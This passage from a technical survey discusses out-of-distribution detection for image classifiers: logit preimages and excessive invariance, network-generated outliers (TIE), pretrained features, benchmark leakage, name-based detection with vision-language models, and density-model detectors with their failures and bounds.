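Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied how different two images can be and still produce the same output in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They define the logit preimage of an input $x$ as the set of all inputs with exactly the same logits as $x$. A network is excessively invariant if this set contains inputs that a person would put in different classes.

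Here the output stays the same even when the input changes in a way that matters to a person. Adversarial attacks usually exploit the opposite fault, altering the output with a tiny change that means nothing to a person.

In a simple version, the task is to decide which of two spheres in 100 dimensions a point is on, where one sphere has radius 1 and the other has radius 10. A classifier could ignore the last coordinate and check whether the length of the other 99 is below 5.5. That length is close to 10 for nearly every point on the outer sphere, so the classifier would look perfect in testing. But if a point on the inner sphere has a last coordinate of 0, changing that coordinate to $\sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$ moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still puts it on the inner one.

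Random testing would almost certainly miss this, because a random point on the outer sphere has a chance of only about $2 \times 10^{-27}$ of fooling the classifier. But the preimage of "inner" is easy to describe. It places no limit on the last coordinate, which anyone who knows the task can see is wrong.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that they could run backwards. It outputs as many numbers as the image has, uses the first few as logits, $z_s$, and ignores the others, $z_n$, when it predicts a class. A digit with 784 pixels would give 10 logits and 774 ignored numbers. An ordinary classifier keeps only the logits, but this one loses no information, so each complete output corresponds to one image.

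To construct an example, they take the logits from one image and the ignored numbers from another, and run the network in reverse:

$$x^{*} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

The new image had exactly the same logits as the first image but looked like the second. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the content of the picture changed completely. The ImageNet network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so it was not unusually poor.

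The same failure appeared in a ResNet-152. Ordinary networks like this one can't run in reverse, so the researchers started from one image and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps until its logits approximately matched those of another image.

A separate classifier trained on the ignored numbers misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for classification using the logits. Either set of numbers was therefore enough to identify nearly every digit, but the network based its prediction only on the logits. If an unusual input changes only the ignored numbers, the prediction does not change.

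Jacobsen and colleagues tried to fix this by training the network so that a second classifier could not read the digit from the ignored numbers. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, with no loss of accuracy on the logits. Swapping the ignored numbers then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. But 27.7% is still far below the 90% error that guessing would give, so the ignored numbers still contained plenty of information about the class.

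Another test added a shortcut to the training images, a single pixel whose position identified the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors when the pixel was present but misclassified 73.8% of images when it was missing. Without the pixel, the invertible network misclassified 57.1% after ordinary training and 34.7% with the new method.

MSP, the energy score and an outlier logit therefore all give a constructed image the same score as the image whose logits it matches, so no threshold on these scores can separate the two. Computing the accepted set more precisely doesn't help, because both images belong to it. A monitor on an earlier layer might still distinguish them if they still differ at that layer.

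The constructed images are worst cases. They show that the accepted set contains images with the wrong content, but not how often a camera would produce one. The benchmark results are better evidence of how often that would happen.

### Generating outliers from the network itself

Training outliers help only when they resemble the outliers that appear later, so *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025) generates them from the network itself. TIE stands for training, inversion and exclusion, the three steps it repeats in every pass through the training data. Network inversion means searching for inputs that produce a chosen output.

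The classifier has one class for each familiar category plus an outlier class, which at first contains only random noise. Each pass then works as follows:

1. The classifier trains on the familiar images and the current outlier class.
2. A second network, the generator, learns to produce images to which the classifier gives chosen class probabilities. An extra term in its loss rewards variety, so that it does not keep producing the same image.
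3. Generated images on which the classifier is too uncertain move into the outlier class for the next pass.

With $m$ classes including the outlier class, the uncertainty measure simplifies to

$$u(p) = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{1 - 1/m}.$$

Uncertainty is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. The cutoff is the average uncertainty on the training images plus half a standard deviation, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident.

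If the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.10. With ten digit classes and one outlier class, a generated image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes has an uncertainty of about 0.20, so it becomes an outlier example. An image with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of only 0.02, so it isn't added to the outlier class, even if it looks nothing like a digit.

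At run time, the detector first flags anything that the classifier assigns to the outlier class. It then applies a score, such as ODIN or the Mahalanobis distance, to the rest. Suhail and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and used the others as unfamiliar data. The last two columns cover only the unfamiliar images that the outlier class missed:

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Flagged by outlier class, noise only | Flagged by outlier class, TIE | FPR@95 on the rest, Mahalanobis | FPR@95 on the rest, ODIN |
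|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / clothing | 23.4% | 89.5% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Digits / CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Clothing / digits | 37.8% | 85.2% | 8.8% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 25.1% | 88.2% | 90.6% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 83.6% | 94.5% | 66.2% |

The generated outliers work much better than plain noise. For a network trained on digits, the FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.2% over the other five datasets.

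That near-zero figure comes from an easy test, because clothing, house numbers and colour photographs all look very different from handwritten digits on a plain background. The experiments did not include a test of whether the network would flag digits withheld from training, which Henzinger and colleagues ran for box monitors. Li and colleagues' dogs are a test of that kind. TIE has no mechanism aimed at such cases, because a network that confidently classifies a dog as a cat is not uncertain.

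The results on photographs are also hard to compare with other detectors. The classifier put 83.6% of CIFAR-100 images in the outlier class, which would be excellent if it put few familiar images there. But it got 14.5% of familiar CIFAR-10 images wrong, and some of those errors may be images it put in the outlier class. Of the CIFAR-100 images that the outlier class missed, the detector still accepted about two thirds or more, whichever score it used. The Mahalanobis distance, which worked best for digits, did no better than chance on these images. Results were better when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, where ODIN accepted 19.2% of the CIFAR-10 images that the outlier class missed.

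### Sampling a preimage or bounding it

TIE's generator samples from preimages. If its target is "a 3, with 95% confidence", each successful output is one member of the preimage of that result. Jacobsen and colleagues' construction also produces samples, but they match the chosen logits exactly.

Sampling scales to images, for which INVPROP and PREMAP cannot describe a whole accepted set. A person can also look at individual samples. In experiments by Suhail and colleagues, the images generated for each class changed from noise into recognisable digits or clothes during training.

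But sampling, like any other testing, can miss a faulty region, and if the generator never produces images from that region, more samples will not help. If every generated image looks like a digit, the accepted set may contain only digits, or the generator may have learned to draw only digits. An over-approximation of the accepted set would include the faulty region.

On small problems, the designer could instead take new training outliers from an under-approximation, as with the two-cluster detector. These would include inputs that the network accepts with high confidence, which TIE's cutoff excludes.

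### When pretraining has covered the outliers

Li and colleagues' strongest examples come from classifiers that learned only a few classes. Many current systems start from a model that has already learned to tell dogs from cats through pretraining on a huge image collection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this pretraining usually helps.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that pretrained features can help a great deal. They left a pretrained image model, DINOv3-L, unchanged and trained a small diffusion model on its features for CIFAR-100 images, without class labels. The detector had an AUROC of 0.943 at distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, a difficult pair. They also tried the Mahalanobis distance with one average for all the data instead of one per class.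 The gap between the two methods nearly disappeared as the pretrained models improved, so the features seem to matter more than the choice of detector.

It is hard to know whether the "unfamiliar" classes were really new to the model. Li and colleagues noticed that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, so these models had already learned to label the outlier classes.

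A newer benchmark indicates how much this could matter. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators kept only the 655 images for which they could agree on a specific name outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

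EVA02-L, a large model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accepted 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD but 65.0% of these 655 images, with the best of 21 detectors in each case. Pretraining is probably only part of the reason for this gap. The people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled the 655 images, and more than half show something closely related to the class on their original label, such as a different breed. Still, the lowest FPR@95 for any classifier on these images was 64.4%, from a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

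This remedy makes preimage methods harder to apply, because the models with the best features are vastly larger than the small convolutional networks that preimage tools already have difficulty with.

### When the benchmark is at fault

A detector can also score badly because the test is wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an example while auditing a detector for scanned documents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, with memos as the unfamiliar class. But the classifier had trained on memos, and they were among the documents used to fit the detector, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

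Balachandran describes this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. A leak can't explain their dog experiment, because the network had never trained on dogs, and the corrected results agree with theirs. Over 19 settings without the leak, a linear classifier with access to the right labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. Balachandran calls this "decodable but not detectable". It matches the error from irrelevant features, where the network has computed the difference but the detector can't identify which of the network's features to use.

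### Naming the outliers in advance

Sometimes the designer does know what to expect, and language offers a cheap way to say so. Vision-language models place images and phrases in the same space, so that a photograph of a fish lies close to the words for it. A method called NegLabel compares an image with the names of the familiar classes, $t_c$, and with a list of other names, $\hat{t}_m$:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x, t_c)}{\sum_c a(x, t_c) + \sum_m a(x, \hat{t}_m)}, \qquad a(x, t) = e^{\cos(x, t)/0.01}.$$

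The detector flags the image when the familiar names have too small a share of the total. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose an unusual fish has a similarity of 0.30 to its closest familiar name and 0.28 to the closest name on the other list. The familiar share is about 88%. Adding the fish's real name to that list, with a similarity of 0.34, cuts the share to about 2%.

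Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several lists on their 655 images. These are the FPR@95 values for SigLIP2-g, the best model in that comparison:

| List of other names | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None (best score from familiar names alone) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a dictionary database | 68.9% |
| Near relatives of each familiar class, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| The true names of the unfamiliar objects | 6.0% |

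The problem is nearly solved with the right names, so this model's features do contain the difference. But more than half of the images still go undetected when the names are good guesses. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore see the list of names as the bottleneck, as the keyboard and porcupine experiment showed on a much smaller scale.

Better guesses help in the cases they cover. Adding a name never raises an image's score, so at a fixed threshold the accepted set can only shrink. But familiar images score lower too, and when the designer lowers the threshold to accept 95% of them again, the detector may also accept some unfamiliar images again.

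### Catching errors instead of new classes

Another answer to Li and colleagues' criticism is that recognising new classes was never the right goal. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* makes this case in its title. On this view, a detector should check whether the network is working under the conditions it was built for, so it is reasonable to ask whether an input's features are unusual for that network.

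*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they discard. Its experiments showed that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection doesn't identify the best ones for catching errors. Yang and colleagues report that when tests include changes in appearance as well as new classes, complex detectors do about as well as plain MSP, or worse.

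Some apparent failures no longer count as failures under the new goal. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs about image captions. The logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of them, no better than chance. But those pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so BART may well be right about many of them, and flagging them all would be a mistake.

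It does not solve the problem of an input like the dog, which belongs to none of the network's three classes. Any label the network gives the dog is an error, and a monitor that accepts the dog has missed that error.

A preimage tool could pursue the new goal by bounding the inputs that the system accepts and mislabels. This is straightforward in the parking task because the correct lot is known for every position, so the tool only has to intersect the network's preimage of "lot 1" with the other three quarters of the square. It is harder for photographs because nobody can write down the set of images that show a dog.

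## Models of the data's density

A classifier that never had to tell cats from dogs may compute the same features for both. A density model of the raw inputs avoids this because it ignores class labels. The designer fits a probability density $p(x)$ to the familiar inputs and accepts a new input when $p(x) > \lambda$. As with other scores, they can set $\lambda$ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

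The accepted set is again a preimage, but $p$ describes where the familiar data lie, while a classifier's logits describe how to label them.

### Where the density comes from

The simplest common choice is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions:

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a mixture with one component per class and a shared covariance. Mixtures suit low-dimensional data or a network's features, but the distribution of image pixels requires a more flexible model.

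A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns the data into points following a standard normal distribution $p_Z$. Its density is

$$p(x) = p_Z(f(x))\, \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second factor corrects for stretching. If $f(x) = 2x$, an interval of length 0.1 becomes one of length 0.2, so the data are packed twice as densely before the mapping as after it. Many flows are stacks of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$, leaves $b$ unchanged, and replaces $a$ with $e^{s(b)}a + t(b)$, where $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks. The layer is invertible because $s(b)$ and $t(b)$ can be recomputed from $b$.

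A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy copy of the data. This prediction can be used to estimate the direction in which the log density rises fastest. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use these directions to carry an input along a smooth path to pure noise. The density at the end of the path, corrected for stretching along the way, gives the density of the input. Most diffusion-based detectors instead measure how well the model reconstructs an input after noise is added to it, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025).

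### Two clusters in the plane

For example, the familiar data might form two equal clusters, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), in the square from −2 to 2 on both axes. Each cluster is a circular normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. A disc of radius $r$ around a centre holds a share $1 - e^{-r^2/0.08}$ of that cluster, so a disc of radius 0.607 holds 99%. Two such discs, one around each centre, fill about 14.5% of the square. They are the accepted set for a density threshold of about 0.02, which is 1% of the density at a cluster's centre.

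If a density model is correct, its boundary depends only on the data and the share of familiar data the designer chooses to accept. The boundary of a classifier with an outlier class also depends on the sampled outliers. Suppose such a classifier learns its training distribution perfectly. If there are as many outliers as familiar points, and the outliers are spread evenly over the square, it accepts a disc of radius 0.53 around each centre, which holds 97% of the cluster. With ten times as many outliers, the radius shrinks to 0.30 and each disc holds only 69%. Kotha and colleagues also discarded outliers close to the familiar data, so their choice of distance would affect the boundary too.

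The density also falls towards zero in every direction, so enlarging the square would add no new accepted regions. By contrast, training does not determine how the classifier behaves outside the square.

Järve and colleagues prove that if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly, ranking inputs by the density of the familiar data gives the highest possible AUROC. In this sense, the two discs in the illustration are the best possible answer, since no other region that holds 99% of the familiar data has a smaller area.

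This works only if the fitted density is right. If the designer fits a single normal distribution to both clusters, its peak is at (0, 0), midway between them, where there is almost no familiar data. The density at the two cluster centres is 62% of that peak, so any threshold that accepts the centres also accepts the points between them.

### House numbers that score above photographs

Something similar happens with images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on one dataset and computed the density it assigned to images from another. They report the result in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

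| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

The difference of 1.075 bits applies to each of an image's 3,072 values, so a model trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns a typical house number about $10^{994}$ times the density of a typical photograph. A density threshold low enough to accept most of the photographs also accepts most of the house numbers.

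Besides Glow, the effect appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. When the datasets were swapped, the detector worked as intended, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

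### Three explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how much the pixels vary. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they sit inside the wider distribution. For example, if the familiar data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect model of the familiar data assigns the unfamiliar points an average log density 1,152 higher than the familiar ones. Making images greyer also raised their density under Glow, which fits this explanation. However, the supporting calculation is approximate and covers a version of Glow whose stretching factor is the same for every image.

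The second explanation is typicality, the idea that samples come from the region that holds most of the probability, which need not be where the density is highest. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, about $10^{217}$ times the density at a typical sample. Yet about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre, and the chance of a sample lying within 25 of it is below $10^{-20}$, because the much larger volume further out outweighs the lower density. On this view, house numbers could have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model even though the model would never generate them.

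Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of $M$ inputs, they accept when

$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\ln p(x_m) \;-\; H \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over the training data. For one input, this accepts a band of densities and rejects values that are too high as well as too low.

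With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of in-distribution batches. But it depended heavily on batches, and a run-time detector usually has to judge one input at a time. Even with 150 images per batch, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. When Glow was trained on photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution of densities as the faces, so no rule based on density alone could separate them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concludes that typicality had not yet worked for single inputs from general distributions.

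What counts as typical is also somewhat arbitrary. Li and colleagues point out that the distance from the centre is only one quantity that settles near a fixed value in high dimensions. The average of the coordinates is another. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the centre has the expected average of zero but is far from the typical distance of 31.6. A point with every coordinate equal to 1 has exactly that distance, but its average is more than 31 standard deviations from zero.

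Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the fitted model instead. The typicality explanation requires house numbers to lie in the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, the region where its density is above zero. They find this implausible because they wouldn't expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with unlimited samples. If the supports don't overlap, the true density of a house number is zero and the model's estimate is wrong.

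The error can be small. In one of their examples, a million familiar images are equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones should have probability zero. If a model spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the unfamiliar images, each of them has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than each familiar image. The model would still generate familiar images 99% of the time, and its average log probability on them would drop by only 0.01. With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each one more likely than a familiar image. Good samples and a good test likelihood are therefore poor evidence that a density threshold will work.

 

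Model error is the most useful of these explanations in practice, because changing the model can help. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that flows learn local correlations between pixels and generic transformations not specific to the training images. Redesigning the coupling layers pushed the flows towards learning the content of the image. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also trained a PixelCNN-type model to give known outliers a low density, and its density on familiar images stayed high. This shows that better solutions exist within the same kind of model, although this training needs examples of the outliers. They acknowledge that it is impossible to test whether the supports really are separate.

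### Density and the probability of being an outlier

Even a perfect density leaves out half of the problem. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs are outliers with density $q(x)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, q(x)}{\alpha\, q(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x)}.$$

This depends on the ratio of $q$ to $p$, and the familiar data contain no information about $q$.

Li and colleagues use an example with a single number as input. Familiar data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A density threshold that rejects 5% of familiar data accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, including 48% of the outliers. A one-sided rule that accepts everything up to 1.645 also rejects 5% of familiar data but accepts only 36% of the outliers. The designer has to know which side the outliers are on to choose this rule.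 If their mean were −2, the same rule would accept 99.99% of them.

A badly wrong density model can therefore be a better detector than the correct one. In this example, the correct model has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that puts the familiar data's mean at −10 fits the data very poorly, but it ranks large numbers as the least familiar and has an AUROC of about 0.92.

How well any score works depends on the outliers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for any detector there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than chance. For a density threshold, they start with a circular normal distribution in the plane and move every sample to the diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The new data lie on a line instead of in a round cluster, but their densities under the original distribution are distributed exactly as before, so the AUROC is 0.5.

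### Better models that detect worse

Li and colleagues found the same tension in trained models. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet, with one component per class, and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The mixture fit familiar images less and less well, but it detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step.

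They also trained RealNVP, another normalizing flow, in several sizes on photographs of faces, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The models with the worst fit detected unfamiliar images poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC. A designer who can measure only the fit to familiar data would not know when to stop improving it.

The third test used a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and scored each image by the model's error in predicting noise added to it. This score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately despite never having trained on them, so a low error did not show that an image resembled the training data.

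Part of the difficulty is deciding which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed may treat any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, which could be accurate but doesn't help to spot an animal that is neither.

### The same data in other coordinates

A density also depends on how the designer represents the input. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* argues this using the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows use. Stretching a region lowers the density there and squeezing it raises the density, although the objects stay the same.

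For an invented example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. Recording $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead loses no information, but it changes the densities of two inputs:

| Recorded quantity | Density at $x = 0.1$ | Density at $x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar data rejects values of $x$ below 0.22 in the first case and above 0.97 in the last. In the middle case, the density is the same everywhere, so it cannot rank the inputs. Under weak conditions, a change of coordinates can make any density uniform, in any number of dimensions.

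A fixed classifier doesn't have this problem, because its classifications stay the same if the new coordinates are converted back before it runs. The change of coordinates does alter a preimage's approximation ratio, because that ratio compares volumes.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that an input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates. If outliers lie entirely outside the support, a perfect model therefore rejects them regardless of the coordinates. The argument about coordinates assumes a positive density everywhere, so the two papers disagree mainly about which outliers matter.

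### Diffusion models on learned features

If coordinates matter, a network's features might suit density models better than pixels do. Järve and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion model on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. These are AUROC values on the OpenOOD benchmark, where ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
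|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP with temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.908 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Diffusion density | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Density at the noise end of the path | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Diffusion loss compared across classes | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |

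On CIFAR-10, the density scores come close to the best detectors, and house numbers are no longer a problem (AUROC 0.933). On ImageNet-200, the diffusion density is barely better than chance at detecting near-OOD images. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes.

The last score performs best on ImageNet-200, but it is closer to a confidence score than to a density. It takes the ResNet's five most likely classes, measures the diffusion model's error when the model is conditioned on each one, and checks whether one class clearly fits best.

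Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are generally better at detecting out-of-distribution data, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The diffusion density easily beats simpler models on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it loses to a single Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. That Gaussian also beats a more flexible Gaussian mixture in five of the six columns.

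The choice of features may matter more. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the diffusion density on ResNet-18 features had an AUROC of 0.731. In 2026, Barkley and colleagues reached 0.943 on the same pair with a diffusion model on DINOv3-L features. The detectors differ in other ways too, but DINOv3-L was trained on far more kinds of image than the ResNet-18. A density model on features also misses any difference between images that the features don't capture.

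### Bounding a density detector's accepted set

The experiments above measured detection on chosen test sets and did not bound any accepted set. Unlike an ordinary ReLU classifier, a density model comes with a limit on the volume of the set it accepts. Its density integrates to 1, so the region where the density exceeds $\lambda$ has a volume below $1/\lambda$.

For images, the limit on the size of the accepted set is extremely strict but doesn't help much. Suppose a flow accepts every 32×32 colour image below 5 bits per dimension. A uniform density over all pixel values would give 8 bits per dimension, so the accepted set fills less than $2^{-3 \times 3072}$, or about $10^{-2774}$, of the space of images. The set still includes a typical house-number image, at 2.389 bits per dimension. In the plane illustration, the same argument gives a limit of 50 on the accepted area, which is useless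 for a square with an area of 16.

Gaussian mixtures also allow bounds on the set where the density exceeds $\lambda$. If a mixture of $K$ components has a density above $\lambda$ at some point, at least one weighted component must exceed $\lambda/K$ there. The points where a given component does so form an ellipsoid, and the union of these ellipsoids is an over-approximation of the set. For the two clusters, the ellipsoids are discs with a radius of 0.651 instead of 0.607, which gives an approximation ratio of 1.15. The points where at least one weighted component exceeds $\lambda$ by itself form an under-approximation, which is almost exact here.

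For a flow whose stretching factor is constant, the accepted set is exactly the preimage of a ball under $f$. If the flow's coupling layers use ReLU networks, a tool such as INVPROP could enclose the ball in a polytope and bound the polytope's preimage. Flows with a varying factor would also need bounds for exponentials and products, and applying the method to images would again involve the difficulties of working in 3,072 dimensions.

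A diffusion density is even harder to bound. Järve and colleagues compute it in 50 steps, with four network runs per step, and estimate the stretching from random samples. A proof would have to propagate bounds through all 200 runs and replace the random estimate with a guaranteed bound.
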